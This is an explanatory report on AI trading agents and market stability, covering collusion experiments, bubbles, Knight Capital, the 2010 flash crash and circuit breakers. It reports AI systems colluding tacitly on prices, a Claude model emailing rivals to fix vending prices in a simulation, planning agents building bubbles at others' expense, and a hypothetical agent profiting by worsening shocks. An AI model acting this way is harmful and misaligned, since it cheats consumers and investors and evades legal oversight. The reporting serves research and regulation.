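An AI might expand more cheaply than Millennium did, because it could run another copy of itself instead of hiring a team. But the copies would need different information, or together they could invest no more than one copy could. Skill in one kind of trading may also not carry over to another. Renaissance couldn't reproduce Medallion's results in its larger funds for outside investors, which use strategies designed for more money, even with the same scientists and computers. Those funds lost more than 10% in 2020, when Medallion gained 76%. In October 2025 two of them lost 14.4% and 15.6%, according to InvestmentNews.

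An agent that has reached its limit would therefore probably gain more by improving its forecasts than by adding capital. If the example agent improved its edge by 10%, its maximum profit would rise by a third, or about $124 million a year, while another $10 billion of capital would add nothing. Each improvement in data, research or computing power is likely to cost more than the last, but the profits could pay for several attempts. If one equally informed rival halved the edge, that would cancel about seven such improvements.

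## Whether the rivals really compete: collusion and manipulation

One large rival with the same information would cut the example agent's maximum profit from $373 million a year to about $47 million, but only if the two compete. If they traded as one and split the proceeds, each would earn about $187 million. They could collude tacitly, without talking to each other. Economists have asked since about 2015 whether pricing software might learn to do this, according to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026).

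### Why holding back can pay

In the earlier example of Kyle's market, a share is worth $2 more than its price, and every 1,000 shares bought raise the price by one cent. Suppose two traders know this and each buys 50,000 shares. The price rises by $1 and each earns $50,000, so together they make as much as a sole insider would. Either could do better by cheating. A trader who bought 75,000 shares would earn $56,250 and leave the other with $37,500. If both simply compete, they earn $44,444 each. (The earlier table gives $47,100 because market makers there had adjusted to the presence of two informed traders.)

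If the two met only once, both would cheat. If they meet every day, a cheat can expect the other to compete from tomorrow on, so cheating gains $6,250 once and costs $5,556 on every later day. For a trader with discount factor δ, holding back pays if

δ ≥ (56,250 − 50,000) / (56,250 − 44,444) = 0.53

Collusion lasts only if tomorrow's profit is worth at least 53% as much to the trader as today's. An agent that accumulates for itself and never spends would therefore make an excellent partner in collusion. Fast reactions also help, because a trader that cheats gets only one second of extra profit if its rival responds within a second.

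Outsiders can undermine any such arrangement. A third trader who had the same information but did not hold back would buy another 50,000 shares and earn $25,000. The two who held back would then earn only $25,000 each, less than they would have made by competing with each other if there were no third trader. Collusion therefore works best where few traders have the information, which is also where competition is already weakest.

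### Programs that learned to keep prices high

Most experiments use Q-learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions. It keeps a table of the long-run profit it expects from each action in each situation, such as charging $1.80 when the rival last charged $1.90. After each round it updates the figure for the action it has just taken:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next round)

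Here α is the weight on new experience. The program usually chooses the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another at random, and does so less often as it learns.

The best-known experiment is by Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two Q-learning programs sold similar products, chose among 15 prices and remembered only the previous round. Without being told to cooperate, they earned about 85% on a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit. The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, which made the first cut unprofitable, and both returned to high prices over the next few rounds. The programs had therefore learned to punish price cuts, rather than just being slow to discover that a lower price would win customers.

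German petrol stations provide the best evidence from a real market. Pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017, but stations didn't announce when they started using it. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2020) inferred the dates in their working paper *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* from abrupt changes in a station's behaviour, such as how often it changed prices and how fast it responded to rivals. Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits, so they used how widely each station's brand had adopted the software to isolate its effect.

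After stations adopted the pricing software, average margins rose by 9% at those with local competitors and didn't rise at those without any. If the software were just better at setting prices, it should have helped isolated stations too. In markets with exactly two stations, margins stayed the same if one adopted the software and rose by 28% if both did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted it, which suggests that the programs took time to learn. Still, the researchers had to infer which stations used the software, and they never saw its code.

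When Fish and colleagues put pairs of GPT-4 agents in a market like Calvano's, the agents needed only a few hundred rounds to reach prices above the competitive level. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes this as apparently the first experiment on autonomous collusion by such agents. Minor changes in the instructions affected the agents' prices. With the wording that produced higher prices, their written plans showed more concern about price wars. In another experiment, from 2024, language-model firms that sold several products divided the market by specialising in different products, although they couldn't communicate. *Institutional AI* (2026) builds on that experiment to test ways to govern such firms.

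When agents can communicate, some fix prices outright. In Andon Labs' simulation with competing vending machines, Claude Opus 4.6 emailed its three rivals and got them to agree on $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. Such an agreement would be illegal among human shopkeepers. Explicit collusion is easier to catch than tacit collusion because an investigator can read the emails.

### How far the experiments exaggerate the danger

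Calvano's programs took about 850,000 rounds to settle down. A shop that changed its prices once a day would need more than 2,300 years to do the same, and would lose money on many of the experiments. But a program that acts once a second gets through 850,000 rounds in about ten days, and a firm can train its program in a simulation first. Slow learning is therefore a good reason to doubt that programs will learn to collude in many shops, but a weak reason to doubt it in electronic markets.

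The similarity of the agents is a more serious problem. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most studies use identical or nearly identical agents in highly simplified markets, and finds that differences in patience make high prices harder to sustain. In the trading example, a partner with a discount factor of 0.4 would cheat every time, however patient the other trader was. Collusion is also harder with more competitors. Calvano's programs earned 64% of the extra monopoly profit when three competed and 56% when four did.

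Both objections are weaker in markets that a few firms dominate, such as the London speed races and the price arbitrage between Ethereum and centralized exchanges. Ordinary companies are also letting AI set prices. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* notes that Delta Air Lines has said it uses generative AI to set some domestic fares.

### Collusion between informed traders

A petrol station owner can see the rival's price across the road, but traders on an exchange usually can't see who bought what. In Kyle's market, the cheat's extra 25,000 shares raise the price by 25 cents, while uninformed orders routinely move it by $1 in either direction, so the other trader could hardly tell that anyone had cheated. Cheating would be just as hard to detect with less uninformed trading, because market makers would react more strongly to every order and both traders would shrink their orders in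 proportion.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, changed Kyle's model by having several informed speculators trade repeatedly and by adding a large group of investors who buy more when the price is low and less when it is high, without using any information about the share's value. Where these investors dominate, prices follow information less closely, and informed orders move prices less. There can then be little enough random trading for the speculators to detect cheating, while they still have a profit worth sharing. Dou and colleagues prove that rational traders can't have both the ability to detect cheating and such a profit if there is a lot of random trading, or if prices are already efficient.

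They then replaced the speculators with Q-learning programs that could see little more than the last period's price and asset value. In quiet, inefficient markets, the programs learned a price-trigger strategy. They traded cautiously as long as the price stayed near the level their joint restraint should produce. If it moved too far from that level, they all traded aggressively for a while, and everyone's profits fell. The threat of lower profits discouraged cheating.

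In other markets, the programs learned no such threat and still earned more than competitors should, because of a bias in how they learned. Suppose a bold order earns $50 on average and a cautious one $40, and a program's estimates start at those values. Then one bold order loses $200. With α at 0.5, and leaving out future rounds, the estimate for bold orders drops to −$75. The program switches to cautious orders and places bold ones only in a few random trials, so it has little chance to correct the estimate. If the bold order had instead made $300, the estimate would have risen to $175, but the program would have kept placing bold orders until ordinary results brought the estimate down.

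Only bad luck, therefore, has a lasting effect on the programs. Large orders have the most variable results, so the programs tend to abandon them. Each program trades less than would be most profitable for it, which raises the profits of all the others.

Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, calls the first mechanism, price triggers, "artificial intelligence" and the second, bias in the programs, "artificial stupidity". The programs' profits were well above the competitive level when random trading was low or high, but not when it was moderate. In some of the simulated markets, profits were close to those of a full cartel. They came mainly from the investors who ignore information when the programs used price triggers, and from random traders when the programs were biased.

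Both mechanisms made it harder to trade without moving the price, and both made prices less accurate. As a rough indication of the loss of accuracy, the two informed traders in the earlier example close 67% of the gap between price and value if they compete, but only 50% if they collude.

Market makers can have a similar problem. Foucault told the Atlanta Fed panel that when he and colleagues let algorithms set the price of an asset in an experiment, the algorithms tended to stop learning before they reached the most competitive price. In the paper, by Colliard, Foucault and Lovo, Q-learning market makers learned to protect themselves against better-informed customers but still charged a markup, which was smaller when more of them competed. Foucault added that the algorithms' behaviour was easy to describe but very difficult to predict or explain, so a regulator couldn't be sure what a new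 rule would do.

As agents become more capable, the collusion that comes from poor learning should fade, while the deliberate-looking kind, which relies on price triggers, should become easier. Dou and colleagues gave all their speculators the same algorithm with the same settings, and they acknowledge that more advanced algorithms could break up collusion that depends on biased learning. They think firms would avoid upgrading, because an upgrading race would leave nobody with much profit. This seems doubtful, since the first firm to upgrade would profit until the others caught up, and the high-frequency traders in Sweden kept getting faster for five years even though their total revenue didn't grow. Collusion through price triggers doesn't depend on a mistake that a more capable agent would correct.

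Goldstein argues that these experiments carry over to real markets better than experiments on people, because the programs behave the same way in a laboratory as outside it. But the simulated market may still differ from a real one. The 2025 paper calls the study qualitative and a proof of concept. Researchers can't easily check it against trading records, because the records don't show which traders use which algorithms.

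### Agents that build bubbles

Ordinary Q-learning reacts to past results. In a second project by the same researchers, the agents also had a planning module, which let them anticipate how an action now would change the market later. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market where some investors buy because the price is rising and sell because it is falling. Arbitrageurs would normally bet against a mispriced share, but in this market they can trade only limited amounts.

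For example, suppose good news makes a $100 share worth $102. The informed agents all buy heavily and push the price to $104. Trend followers see the rise, and their buying takes the price to $107. The agents sell to them on the way up and down, and the price ends at $102. Someone who bought at $106 has lost $4 a share, mostly to the agents.

People who try this without an explicit agreement face two obstacles. First, once the bubble is large, following the plan is no longer in each participant's interest. At $107 everyone wants to sell before the others do. Knowing this, each would rather sell at $106, and by the same reasoning at $105, so the plan may collapse before it starts. Second, punishment is weak, because if somebody sells early and no large bubble forms, the others have no big profit to withhold from the cheat.

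The planning agents overcame both obstacles without communicating. They used what Dou calls compounded price-trigger rules, which resemble the simpler triggers but, according to Goldstein, require more to sustain. Presumably the agents respond to the price at several stages of the plan, so that an agent that sells too early loses more than the profit on a single bubble. Where trend following was strong, the agents settled on this strategy and made prices considerably more volatile. They also created negative bubbles, pushing prices too low and then buying.

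The second project goes further than the first, in which the agents earned more by trading less and the harm to others was gradual. In the second, they made money by pushing prices away from value, so their profits depended on the mispricing that competition is supposed to remove. This result requires enough trend followers, and arbitrageurs who are too constrained to stop the bubble. An arbitrageur with plenty of capital could sell at $107 and take much of the agents' profit.

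Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, had already described such an agent in a May 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024). He imagined a trading program named Flo that studies other traders' behaviour instead of what shares are worth. Flo might learn that its best profits come in unstable markets, and would then have a reason to make a shock worse. This tendency might not show on a normal day. The danger is different from agents all selling in the same panic, because those agents lose money together and Flo would gain.

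Hall stressed that he was describing future agents and hadn't seen this in the market. He cited a Dutch regulator's survey, which found that trading firms used mostly simple statistical methods and few neural networks. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that AI in finance was not yet a systemic risk (Gerace, *AI in finance not a systemic risk yet but needs monitoring*, 2025). By November 2026 he was warning that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published two weeks later, noted that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control agents, individually and when many interact.

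### India's case against Jane Street

A trader can profit from moving a price without partners or even AI. On 3 July 2025 India's securities regulator, SEBI, barred the American firm Jane Street from Indian markets and ordered it to hand over about $570 million in allegedly unlawful gains. Much of the case concerns days when options on the Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares, expired.

SEBI's main example is Jane Street's trading on 17 January 2024. SEBI alleges that the firm bought about $525 million of bank shares and futures that morning, which supported the index, while using options to bet more than seven times as much that the index would fall. Later in the day the firm sold the shares and futures. By SEBI's account, the firm lost about $7 million on those and made about $88 million on the options.

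Jane Street denied manipulation and told its staff that this was "basic index arbitrage trading". Options implied a different price for the index than the shares did, so the firm bought the cheaper one and sold the more expensive one, which tends to bring the two prices together. SEBI's main reply is that the two sides roughly match in ordinary arbitrage, whereas Jane Street's options position was several times larger than its purchases of shares and futures.

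Jane Street deposited the money, and SEBI let it resume trading later that July. In September 2025 the firm appealed to India's Securities Appellate Tribunal, arguing that SEBI had withheld documents it needed for its defence. The July order was interim and gives only SEBI's preliminary view.

Whatever the outcome, the alleged scheme shows how a manipulator could profit from the price impact that limits an ordinary trader's growth. If the example agent buys $10 million of one of its stocks, it raises the price by about 20 basis points, which costs it up to $20,000. If it also held derivatives with the same exposure as $100 million of the stock, the same rise would earn it $200,000 on them.

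### Whether the law applies

American antitrust law prohibits agreements to restrain trade. Firms that watch one another and keep their prices high without agreeing to do so aren't breaking it, and programs that learn to do the same have made no agreement. Goldstein says regulators require evidence of communication or intent because they assume people could hardly sustain collusion without either. The simulations undermine that assumption for algorithms, and he argues that the rules may have to change.

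It is hard to say what the new rule should be. A ban on learning to collude would be difficult to apply to informed traders, since they collude by buying fewer shares than they profitably could, and no law obliges anyone to trade more. Courts could look for an agreement elsewhere, such as in competing firms' use of the same algorithm supplier. The US Justice Department argued along these lines in its 2024 suit against RealPage, whose software recommended rents to competing landlords. But two funds that happen to use the same language model have agreed on much less than those landlords allegedly did.

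Bubbles are easier for the law to reach. One of the main American provisions on manipulation covers trades made to induce others to trade, but a program's purpose may be impossible to establish. The European Union's rules, which Britain has largely kept, also cover trades likely to give misleading signals or hold a price at an artificial level, whatever the trader intended. Hall adds that British regulators hold the human manager responsible for an algorithm's conduct. He suggests training agents on the rule book, then testing whether they value compliance or only avoid getting caught.

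Rivals are most likely to collude when only a few have the same information, they all expect to trade against one another for a long time, and cheating quickly shows up in prices. Two copies of the example agent with different owners could meet all of these conditions during the months before other traders matched them. An owner who judged the agent on each week's profit would make it less patient and so less likely to keep colluding. Even if the copies colluded perfectly, they would earn no more together than one agent could earn alone, so price impact would still limit their joint profit unless they also manipulated prices.

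## What happens when a trading algorithm runs out of control

If a firm's program trades badly, its rivals should take the firm's money and put it out of business. That is roughly what happened to the broker Knight Capital in 2012, when its faulty software lost about $460 million in 45 minutes. But in 2010, a badly designed selling program set off a crash in which other programs sold too, and investors who had nothing to do with the original sale lost money.

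### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges until it had filled the whole order. The fullest account of the accident is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

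The fault started with a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg used a running count of the shares it had traded to stop when an order was complete. Programmers moved that count to another part of the software in 2005 and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched it on.

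Knight began installing the new code on the router's eight servers on 27 July. A technician missed one of them, and nobody checked the work.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems began emailing staff an error message that read "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

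When trading began, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had the count that would have stopped it. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second.

Senior staff at Knight noticed at the open that large positions were building up in an account for unmatched trades. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the orders, and the monitoring screen didn't display it. By the end, Knight had $6.65 billion of unwanted positions. If they grew at a steady rate, they would have passed the limit within the first second.

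Engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost about 7% of the total, or $10 million a minute, because its own orders moved prices against it. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. Traders who sold to Knight at inflated prices gained, but investors who bought the same shares that morning overpaid.

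A group of financial firms rescued Knight with $400 million a few days later, and in July 2013 it merged with the trading firm GETCO. Knight also paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges. These were the first the SEC (2013) had brought under its market access rule, which already required brokers to block erroneous orders. The market ended Knight's independence, but no rival or lender could have acted in time to prevent the loss.

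Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices. Knight fixed that system, but the SEC found that the firm hadn't broadly considered whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

At Knight's rate of loss, the example agent's $10 million would last about a minute. A broker wouldn't normally let such a small customer build up billions of dollars in positions, but Knight was its own broker.

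### The crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices were already falling on 6 May 2010, partly because of the Greek debt crisis. That afternoon a mutual fund company began selling $4.1 billion of E-minis (75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index) to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. The official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* by the CFTC (the US futures regulator) and the SEC, found that the fund's program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

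| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remain, and the futures exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Futures trading resumes, and prices stabilise and then rise |
| 2:47:15 | Procter & Gamble shares reach a low of $39.37 |
| 2:47:54 | Accenture shares trade at one cent |
| 3:08 | Futures are almost back to their earlier price |

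Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used confidential records of more than 15,000 accounts to see who had bought from the fund (*The Flash Crash*, 2017). They identified traders who normally bought and sold all day while holding little, and called the 16 most active ones high-frequency traders and the rest market makers. During the crash and the three days before it, the two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund was selling.

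Both groups bought at first. The high-frequency traders then began passing contracts among themselves, which created a lot of trading but little lasting demand. Just before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts as the market fell.

This extra trading made the fund's program sell faster, because its target depended on volume. CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, reported in *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010) that about 74,000 contracts changed hands between 2:30 and 2:35, and 248,000 between 2:40 and 2:45. A target of 9% of that volume would have meant selling about 1,300 contracts a minute in the first period and 4,500 in the second.

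The high-frequency traders hadn't malfunctioned. On ordinary days they also tended to buy as prices rose and sell as prices fell, and Kirilenko and colleagues found no significant change in that pattern during the crash. Market makers normally bought as prices fell, which cushions the fall, but their pattern changed during the crash. The researchers conclude on the LSE's business blog that high-frequency traders are not simply an electronic version of traditional market makers.

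Most of the remaining contracts went to traders who could hold more of them, probably because they were selling shares at the same time. Those sales spread the selling from the futures market to the stock market.

The pause lasted five seconds. The exchange's system stops trading when a chain of stop orders would move the price too far. Stop orders sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. During the pause, traders could enter or cancel orders but not trade, and an auction then set the reopening price. Futures recovered after that, but many shares kept falling because buyers had withdrawn. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Many of these trades came from small investors' orders.

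The causes are still disputed. CME Group argued four days later that there was no sign algorithms had caused the crash in its markets. It blamed differences between the stock exchanges' rules. When the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a falling share, orders went to other exchanges that had fewer buyers and no such rule. This would help explain how Accenture traded at one cent after futures had started to recover, but not why futures fell first. CME also had an interest in defending its own market.

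The data company Nanex argued that the fund couldn't have driven prices down, because it only posted offers and waited for buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen studied the fund's trades and found that half its orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with pushing E-mini prices down using large sell orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year, but the plea doesn't establish how much his orders contributed to the crash.

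The size of the sale can't fully explain the fall in prices. The fund had sold about 35,000 contracts when prices reached their low, and it sold the remaining 40,000 while they were recovering. The number of willing buyers had changed more than the fund's selling had.

### Errors that others correct and errors that others spread

Whether an error grows depends on how other traders respond to the price change it causes. Suppose a mistaken sale lowers a price by 1%, and every 1% fall leads others to place orders that lower it by a further k%. The total fall is then

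1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k) percent

as long as k is between −1 and 1. If others buy because the share is now cheap, k is negative. With k at −0.5, the price ends up only 0.67% lower, and the buyers profit at the expense of whoever made the mistake. If others sell, k is positive. The fall doubles to 2% when k is 0.5 and reaches 10% when k is 0.9. At 1 or above, it continues until somebody changes their behaviour or the market closes.

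Other traders may sell for two reasons. They may imitate the sale because they think the seller knows something. As in Kyle's model, market makers lower the price more after a sale where they expect better-informed traders, so a market full of accurate AI agents would react more strongly to one agent's mistake. Traders may also know that the sale is a mistake and sell anyway, because they expect the price to fall further before it recovers. That can be sensible for each of them. Somebody who bought E-minis at 2:44 and had to sell a minute later would have lost money despite being right about what the contracts were worth.

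Rivals' response to an error can also change as the error grows. In the 2010 flash crash, high-frequency traders first limited the fall in prices by buying, but once their holdings were near their usual maximum, they began selling and added to the fall. Competition is therefore a good check on errors that are small compared with what rivals can hold.

Many agents may also make the same error independently. If the example agent sold its whole portfolio by mistake, it would move prices by about 0.9 basis points and lose roughly $900. If 1,000 such agents with different owners shared a flaw and sold on the same day, they would sell $10 billion of shares. Under the square-root law, prices would fall by about 28 basis points. Each owner would lose about $28,000, roughly 30 times the loss if only one agent made the error, even if no other trader panicked.

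### Would AI agents run together?

In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) made AI agents investors in a simulated mutual fund to test whether they would withdraw their money together. Each agent could redeem its share immediately for a fixed amount or stay for a later payment that depended on the economy. The fund had to sell assets at a loss to pay those who left, so every redemption hurt those who stayed.

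For example, suppose 100 investors each have $1 in the fund, 80 of them are free to leave, and the fund must sell $1.20 of assets for every $1 it pays out. It will then earn 50% on whatever is left. If W investors leave, each of the others receives

1.5 × (100 − 1.2W) / (100 − W) dollars

Someone who stays gets $1.50 if nobody leaves, $1.05 if 60 leave, and $0.37 if 79 leave. Staying is better than leaving with $1 as long as no more than 62 others leave. So it makes sense to stay if you expect the others to stay, and to leave if you expect nearly all of them to leave.

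The researchers compared Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error, with language models, which reasoned from a written description. Both kinds left when the economy was weak and stayed when it was strong. When the economy was between these extremes and either outcome was reasonable, the Q-learning programs all made the same choice, while some language models left and others stayed. The language models formed different expectations of one another, even though they were identical and had the same instructions.

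The results changed when the researchers added a risk that the fund would pay nothing, while keeping the average payment the same. The language models took this into account correctly, but the Q-learning programs all redeemed, even in a strong economy. They learned from defaults to avoid staying in the fund, through the same bias that made Dou and colleagues' trading programs too cautious. That bias raised profits for all the trading programs, but it left all the Q-learning programs in this experiment worse off.

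The language models made more consistent choices when each was given its own slightly inaccurate information about the economy, because they could base their expectations on it. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), the researchers' summary for the European Central Bank, concludes that an agent's design is itself a source of financial instability.

The experiment is good evidence that two kinds of agent can behave very differently in the same situation, since the researchers controlled everything else. It is weak evidence about how often real runs would happen, because the game has only one decision and a few possible payments, and a real fund manager would probably not let a program learn about defaults by going through them. The language models' disagreement could also be an advantage, since the fund in the example can lose 60 investors and still reward the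 rest.

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, use theory to ask how AI would affect the chance of a crisis. In their model, traders decide whether to run or stay, and a crisis happens if the share who run exceeds the financial system's resilience. Staying costs c and pays b if there is no crisis. An AI that tries to get out always succeeds, while a person succeeds with probability p. If AI agents make up a share μ of traders, a crisis happens whenever resilience is below

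(c / b) × [(1 − μ) × p + μ]

Suppose c is half of b and people get out 60% of the time. The threshold is 0.3 without AI, 0.4 if half the traders are AI agents, and 0.5 if all are. If every level of resilience from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the chance of a crisis rises from 30% to 50% as AI agents replace people. Traders have more reason to leave first when others can leave faster.

The model also implies that better information makes runs more complete without making them more likely. When traders can judge the system's resilience precisely, either nearly all of them run or nearly none do. Shared data can make matters worse by helping AI agents coordinate on running.

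Nobody has measured the inputs to this formula. The result depends on people being worse than AI agents at getting out, and if p were 1, the share of AI agents wouldn't matter. Danielsson and Uthemann also expect crises that once took days or weeks to take minutes or hours. This is plausible, since the 2010 crash took minutes, but it is their judgement and doesn't follow from the formula, which doesn't include time.

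Paul Kedrosky simulated a market in which AI agents watch one another and adapt. He told the Atlanta Fed panel that once such agents make up about 6% of the market, or even less, trading quickly becomes synchronised and a series of crises follows. He called the work "purely experimental" and gave no details of the agents or the market, so nobody can tell from the talk whether the 6% depends on his assumptions. His simulation should carry much less weight than the other two studies. Anand and colleagues cite an estimate that machine-learning algorithms already do 60–70% of share trading in the United States, yet constant crises haven't followed. The threshold must at least depend on how the agents learn and how much they see of one another.

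Thierry Foucault, on the same panel, doubted that AI must lead to herding. One online marketplace offers more than 4,000 datasets, so funds with the same algorithm can reach different conclusions if they buy different data. Kedrosky's other simulation gave language models disguised versions of seven financial crises since the Great Depression. The models tended to overreact to minor trouble and react too little to real crises. If trading agents behaved like this, they might cushion the start of a crash, then all register their losses at about the same time.

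### AI agents that lost their own money

The accidents involving AI agents so far have been isolated errors. In March 2025 an intruder got into the control panel of AIXBT, an AI agent that comments on cryptocurrencies, and made it send 55.5 ether, worth about $106,000. In February 2026 a trading agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to give a stranger a few hundred dollars' worth of a cryptocurrency token and instead sent about 5% of the token's total supply. The market value was at least $250,000, but the stranger reportedly got only about $40,000 because selling so many tokens pushed the price down.

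Like the Claude shopkeeper that sold tungsten cubes at a loss, these agents lost money to whoever took the other side of their trades. The 32 Alpha Arena accounts that lost about a third of their money on the same few stocks came closer to making a shared mistake, but they had only $320,000 between them, too little to noticeably move a large technology company's share price. None of these cases shows what would happen if agents with billions of dollars made the same mistake together.

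### Early signs

Knight and the 2010 crash suggest different things to watch for.

| | Isolated error | Spreading error |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | A program sends more orders than its instructions require | Many traders start selling, or buying, at once |
| Volume | One trader's share of volume jumps | Total volume jumps, but intermediaries' holdings barely change |
| Prices | Unusual moves are limited to what one program trades | Prices that normally move together, such as futures and shares, separate |
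| Order book | Others keep offering to trade | Offers to buy disappear as prices fall |
| Who can see it first | The owner or broker | The exchange or regulator |

An owner can look for the first kind of error without knowing anything about rivals. Knight could have caught its error by comparing the orders leaving its router with those entering it. The second kind is harder to detect, because traders can see the offers in the order book but not who made them or how much each trader already holds. But a regulator could check for one warning sign before any trading goes wrong, by counting how many large agents use the same model and data.

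## What circuit breakers and kill switches can stop

Spotting an error helps only if someone can then stop it. In the US stock market, an order from the example agent must pass its broker's limits before it reaches an exchange. The agent's owner can use a kill switch to cancel orders still waiting there. If prices move too far anyway, the exchanges pause trading in one stock or in all of them.

### From the broker to the whole market

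The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). The rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to check orders before sending them. A broker must set a credit limit for each customer and reject orders that are too large, badly mispriced or apparently duplicated. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a summary by the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, adds that the broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year. The broker must keep control of the limits itself, but JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access* describes a narrow exception. A broker may hand certain regulatory checks to a client that is also a broker, but only if the client is better placed to do them and isn't trading for its own account.

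Suppose the example agent's broker let it hold at most $20 million of shares. If the agent malfunctioned and bought as fast as Knight Capital's router did in 2012, it would reach that limit in about eight seconds. If it then lost 7% of the position, as Knight did, it would lose $1.4 million of its $10 million. Knight was already subject to Rule 15c3-5, so the rule helps only if a broker's limits can block orders. An agent with accounts at ten brokers would have ten separate limits, and no broker would see its total position.

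European rules are similar. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires trading firms to check orders before submitting them and to have real-time alerts for disorderly trading. A firm may release a blocked order only as a temporary exception that its risk managers have reviewed and a designated person has approved.

The same regulation requires firms to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every exchange they use. According to ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, the switch can be a set of gradual procedures, as long as a single decision is enough to withdraw every order. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to have their own arrangements for suspending a member's access. But a kill switch can't undo trades. If Knight had used one after ten minutes, it would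 still have held well over $1 billion of unwanted positions.

The exchanges' own controls respond to prices, no matter who is trading. US exchanges introduced price bands for individual stocks after the 2010 crash. For a large stock, the bands are normally 5% above and below its average price over the previous five minutes, and exchanges won't execute trades outside them. If a stock has averaged $100, nobody can sell it for less than $95, so a repeat of Accenture's one-cent trades should be impossible. Market-wide halts depend on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close.

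| Trigger | What happens | Who has discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes for a large stock stay at the edge of its band for 15 seconds | Trading in that stock pauses for 5 minutes | The exchange that lists the stock can extend the pause |
| S&P 500 falls 7% before 3:25 pm | All US stocks halt for 15 minutes | None in normal use; the SEC has emergency powers |
| S&P 500 falls 13% before 3:25 pm | All US stocks halt for another 15 minutes | As above |
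| S&P 500 falls 20% at any time | Trading ends for the day | As above |

### How the halts have worked

The 7% halt stopped US trading four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread.

| Date | Time of the halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 am | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 am | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 am | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 pm | −5.2% |

The index never reached 13%, and trading resumed in an orderly way after each halt. An industry working group later concluded that the halts had calmed the market and done no harm, but its members included the exchanges that run the halts, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the halts. Prices fell further after three of the four halts, but this wasn't a failure. Investors had good reason to think companies were worth less, and a halt is only meant to give them time to work out how much less.

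Price bands worked much less well on 24 August 2015, when fears about China's economy made US shares open sharply lower and exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 stocks and funds. Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share themselves. Market makers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning many of the underlying shares were paused or hadn't opened yet, so market makers couldn't tell what the baskets were worth and stopped quoting prices. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly fell by about 26%, while the index was down only about 5%.

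The pauses protected individual stocks but made other securities harder to price. The late openings also distorted the index that triggers the market-wide halt, because it still used the previous closing price for stocks that hadn't traded yet. Exchanges have since changed how they reopen a stock after a pause.

China's market-wide circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From 4 January 2016, a 5% fall in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. Both happened on the first day. On 7 January the index fell 5% in the first 15 minutes, and its loss reached 7% a minute or two after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

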